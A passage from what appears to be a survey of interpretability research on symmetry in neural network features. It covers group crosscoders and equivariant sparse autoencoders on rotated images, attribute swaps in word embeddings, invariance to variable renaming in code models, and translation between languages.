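The studies of curves, weekdays and character counts each had a known quantity to vary: an angle, a day or a number of characters. Most features of a language model have no such quantity. A feature that responds to legal language, for example, has no obvious neighbouring feature. Extending the approach to these features requires a way to sort them by symmetry automatically, a transformation of text that affects many features at once, or both. So far, the automatic methods come from work on images.

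### Sorting features by how they transform

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, modified the sparse autoencoder to find feature families without having to identify them by eye. A group crosscoder receives a layer's activations for one image and is trained to predict the activations for every transformed version of that image. Gorton used a group of 32 transformations, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a flip. The activations came from the last of the early InceptionV1 layers that researchers had already described in detail.

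Let x be the activation vector at one point of the original image, and let x_g be the vector at the matching point after transformation g. The crosscoder computes non-negative feature strengths fᵢ from x alone. Training minimises

Σ_g |x_g − x̂_g|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|, where x̂_g = b_g + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,g.

The first term measures the prediction error over all 32 versions, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each feature's dictionary vector dᵢ therefore consists of 32 blocks, one for each transformation. If the feature is an upward-facing curve, its block for a quarter turn is roughly the direction for a sideways-facing curve.

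Rotating a feature then amounts to rearranging its blocks. Gorton compared two features by trying all 32 rearrangements and taking the highest cosine similarity, so that rotated or mirrored copies count as the same. A two-dimensional map based on this measure showed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had proposed in 2020. The blocks also show the symmetry of a single feature. A line detector's blocks repeat after half a turn, while a curve detector's repeat only after a full turn.

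Gorton presents these results as maps and plots, without a score for how well the clusters match the known families. A map of an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features separated the families less clearly, but it used plain cosine similarity, which does not detect rotated copies. So some of the improvement may come from the similarity measure rather than the new training method.

### One matrix for a rotation

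A group crosscoder's dictionary grows with the size of the group. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by assuming that one matrix describes what a rotation does to every feature. If the activation for an image x is a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, then the activation after a quarter turn g should be

a(g·x) = Σᵢ fᵢ (M dᵢ).

The strengths stay the same, and M transforms all the directions together. An ordinary autoencoder might need four separate directions to represent one shape in four orientations.

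Erdogan and Lucic train the autoencoder and the matrix M separately. In one version, the autoencoder must produce the upright image's activation however the image was turned. Two other versions reconstruct only upright images. One of these also penalises differences in feature strengths between turned and upright images, and the other penalises differences in outputs. They fit M by minimising |a(gᵖ·x) − Mᵖa(x)|² over many images and numbers of turns p. Since p includes a full turn, the training also penalises a matrix that does not return the activations to their starting values.

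The table gives the share of the variance in the rotated activations that M explains, compared with simply assuming that rotation changes nothing.

| Model and images | Assuming no change | With M |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, drawn shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Small MLP, drawn shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| Large convolutional network, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
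| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

*Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports that a single matrix, M, describes rotation in autoencoders trained on synthetic images. M describes rotation almost completely in the small networks but only partly in the larger models, where most of its high score comes from activations that hardly change. Of the variance left unexplained by assuming that activations do not change, M accounts for 99 per cent in the small convolutional network, but 62 per cent in the vision transformer shown shapes, 48 per cent for blood cells and 37 per cent for galaxies.

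Erdogan and Lucic built artificial 16-dimensional activations out of 8 to 32 features, each with four transformed versions, so that they could compare the learned features with known ones. The equivariant autoencoders reconstructed these activations worse than ordinary ones. But as the number of features grew, the equivariant ones matched the true features more closely and were better at detecting which were active. The researchers suspect that ordinary autoencoders learn mixtures that help reconstruct several inputs but correspond to no true feature.

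This is a useful warning, because researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error. But the artificial data obeyed the assumed symmetry exactly, so the experiment shows only that a correct assumption helps. It didn't test how much a wrong one would harm the results.

On the drawn shapes, the researchers trained classifiers to answer 180 yes-or-no questions from the reconstructions. At least one equivariant version beat all four ordinary autoencoders in 79 of 80 combinations of settings and question types. In a typical setting, the score for finding a given shape in a given position and orientation was 0.51, compared with 0.34 for the best ordinary autoencoder. For finding the shape anywhere, the scores were 0.75 and 0.67. The larger gain may partly be an artefact, because the equivariant reconstruction applies M once for each quarter turn of the image, which gives the classifier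 information about orientation.

The galaxies and blood cells are a fairer test because their types do not depend on orientation and the classifiers used only the feature strengths. The equivariant autoencoders again gave the most accurate classifiers, but their reconstructions were usually worse.

### What would replace rotation in text?

Both methods need pairs of inputs related by a known transformation. For text, the transformation should apply to most passages, change one thing at a time and have an inverse. The researcher also has to know which tokens in the original and transformed passages correspond to each other.

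Advancing the weekdays in a text meets most of these conditions but affects few passages. Moving text to a later position affects every passage but tests only how the model handles position. Other candidates are swapping an attribute such as gender, renaming people or variables, and translating between languages, which would test more of what a language model represents.

### Swapping one attribute

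In many word embedding models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen", so the four vectors roughly form a parallelogram. Swapping a word's gender leaves its other attributes unchanged, and swapping it twice restores the original word, so one attribute gives the group Z₂. With d independent attributes, the swaps can be applied in any order, and their combinations form a group of 2ᵈ elements.

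Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the parallelograms from word statistics. In their model, word i has d attributes αᵢᵏ, each equal to +1 or −1, and each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. The co-occurrence of two words, relative to chance, is then a product of d factors, and its logarithm is a sum. If both values of every attribute are equally common, the logarithm is

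constant + Σₖ γₖ αᵢᵏ αⱼᵏ,

where γₖ is the strength of attribute k. Apart from the constant, this is the inner product of two vectors with coordinates √γₖ αᵏ. If γ is 0.55 for gender and 1.10 for royalty, the vectors are:

| | Gender | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0.74 | −1.05 |
| woman | −0.74 | −1.05 |
| king | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| queen | −0.74 | 1.05 |

Swapping gender reverses the sign of the first coordinate. Every irreducible representation of this group acts on a single number and either keeps or reverses its sign, so the group produces separate directions and no circles.

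The usual analogy arithmetic is not an action of this group. Adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" gives "queen", but adding it again gives (−2.22, 1.05), which is not a word in the table. Applying a reflection twice does return to "king". *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer* (Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues, 2020) used reflections to change attributes such as gender. The method requires no label for whether a word is male or female, and it did not change words that lack the attribute.

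Korchinski and colleagues compared their theory with Wikipedia text and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Accuracy barely fell when they deleted the direct co-occurrences between the paired words of a category, such as "king" and "queen". The circle formed by the months survived a similar deletion. Karkada and colleagues explain the analogies and the circle in related ways. Hidden attributes with separate values produce the parallelograms behind analogies, while a hidden position on a continuous scale produces curves such as the circle of months.

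However, a parallelogram is weaker evidence of symmetry than a circle with equal steps. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, the parallelograms remain exact even if one value of an attribute is much rarer than the other. In that case, swapping the two values changes the associations between words, so the statistics are no longer symmetric under the swap.

The group is also harder to define for whole passages than for single words. Both "him" and "his" can become "her", so a word-by-word swap has no unique inverse. Words with several meanings also complicate the model. These results concern the geometry of word vectors and do not test whether a transformer's layers process the two genders in matching ways.

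### Renaming people and variables

Renaming is a cleaner case. Swapping "Alice" and "Bob" throughout a story should also swap them in the answer to "Who has the key?" The permutations of n names form the group Sₙ. In computer code, the symmetry can be exact. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) replaces every variable name consistently and never gives two variables the same name, so the program's behaviour doesn't change.

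Language models do not fully respect this symmetry. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) cites work in which performance on coding tasks fell by up to 70 per cent after edits, including renaming, that did not change a program's meaning. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists an earlier study in which plausible new names caused failures. Some dependence on names is useful, because programmers choose names that describe what a variable does. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes this tension between informative names and invariance, but its experiments do not identify the mechanism inside the models.

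*Names Don't Matter* argues that more varied training data cannot solve the problem because each token has its own learned vector, so it builds the invariance into the architecture. That is a good argument if the symmetry must be exact, but a network might still learn an approximate one. Number tokens also start with unrelated vectors, yet small networks learn to add them almost equivariantly.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) explains how symmetric weights could arise. In the simplest task it studies, a model sees "a b" and later "a", and has to predict "b". The rule is the same for any other pair of tokens. The paper proves that if the attention and output weights start as combinations of a few basic matrices, training keeps them in that form. These matrices compare a token with itself or a memorised partner,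 or a position with itself or an earlier one.

The token matrices commute with every renaming that preserves the memorised pairs, which is the condition for symmetric weights. Musat and colleagues did not prove that training reaches such weights from other starting points, but their experiments suggest it does. They also used the matrices to detect circuits automatically in trained models. The tasks were artificial, so training on ordinary text may produce less regular weights.

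Even exact symmetry under renaming need not create a family of copied features. One attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the same token can work for every name, much as one convolutional filter works at every position. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on algebra problems in which the symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy and could handle groups absent from training. They learned to copy answers, recognise the identity element and rule out impossible answers. Arranging the symbols in a fixed circle would not have helped, because no symbol had a fixed place in the group.

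In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) look for symmetry in the output weights of language models. They study an idealised last layer in which training can choose the context vectors and output weights freely, within a limit on their size. If the correct predictions for a set of words have a symmetry, the best weights have it too. Fully interchangeable words should have output vectors at equal angles to one another. For the days of the week, the inner product of two output vectors should depend only on how far apart the days are in the weekly cycle, which makes the table of inner products circulant. They report that open-weight models approximately show both patterns, with kitchen utensils as an example of interchangeable words.

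The utensils are weak evidence of a learned symmetry. Five unrelated vectors of equal length in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Once their average is subtracted, every pair has a cosine similarity of about −1/4, which is what the theory predicts for five interchangeable words. The weekday score has the same problem, because a table with the same value for every pair of different words is also circulant. Both scores are informative only when compared with those of unrelated words. Yao and colleagues cite a similar objection to studies that treat perpendicular directions as a sign of learned structure.

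### Translating between languages

Swapping English and French throughout a text twice should restore the original, but translating a sentence into French and back often gives a paraphrase. These swaps therefore form a group only if all sentences with the same meaning are treated as equal. Translation also changes the number and order of tokens, so there is no general way to match them one to one.

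*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared the 20 most useful features for classifying text in different languages. The sets differed, but a significant share of the features was useful across languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that other features are specific to one language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) examines at which layers the language and the content of a multilingual model's output become fixed.

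Shared features are evidence of invariance, because the same direction responds to a concept in several languages. Equivariance would require a consistent rule for how the rest of the activation changes with the language. One could test this by fitting a matrix that converts English activations into French ones on texts about cooking, then checking whether it also works on texts about law. Counting shared features does not test for such a rule, so the evidence for equivariance under translation is the weakest of the three.

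### What a symmetry would save

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of a description without such structure a "complexity tax". A dictionary breaks a model into many small features and interactions, even where a simpler description exists. Suppose ten features represent the number of characters in a line and ten represent the line width, giving 100 possible interactions between them. If the interaction depends only on the difference between two evenly spaced positions, there are 19 distinct values, and a geometric description may need only one rotation.

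The same researchers warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of time and is straightforward mainly for known continuous variables. In their own work, they made little progress with activation patching and classifiers until they looked at dictionary features. In hindsight, they had been testing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They used the features to identify which quantities to study, then used the geometry to explain how those features fit together. Starting with a dictionary and then studying the geometry is probably the most practical way to use the approach when the symmetry is unknown.

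It is unclear how often such an effort would be worthwhile. The clustering search that found the circles of days and months turned up few other irreducible multidimensional features with a clear meaning. Such features may be rare, or people may fail to recognise them. By design, the search would also miss symmetries that act on a single direction, such as swapping a two-valued attribute, and those that exist only in an attention head's weights, as symmetry under renaming may. The shortage of circles is therefore evidence that there are not many cyclic families, but it is not evidence against symmetry in general.

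Looking for a symmetry can also lead to imposing one that the data doesn't have. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated 180 degrees, so an autoencoder forced to give both the same features would discard the difference between them. Similarly, swapping "Paris" and "Rome" may be harmless in a story whose characters have those names, but it makes true statements false in a geography lesson.

Fitting a matrix does not remove this risk. If there are fewer pairs of texts than dimensions, some matrix will almost always fit the examples exactly, as with the seven weekdays. Yao and colleagues discuss the same problem in comparisons between models, where a measure that permits any invertible linear map cannot tell two representations apart if there are too few inputs. A proposed symmetry of text should therefore predict new pairs better than a matrix fitted to shuffled pairs, and better than the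 assumption that nothing changes.

A symmetry that passes such tests can save a lot of work, as it did in the compact proofs for the S₅ networks. Researchers would still have to record which names, words or contexts break the symmetry.
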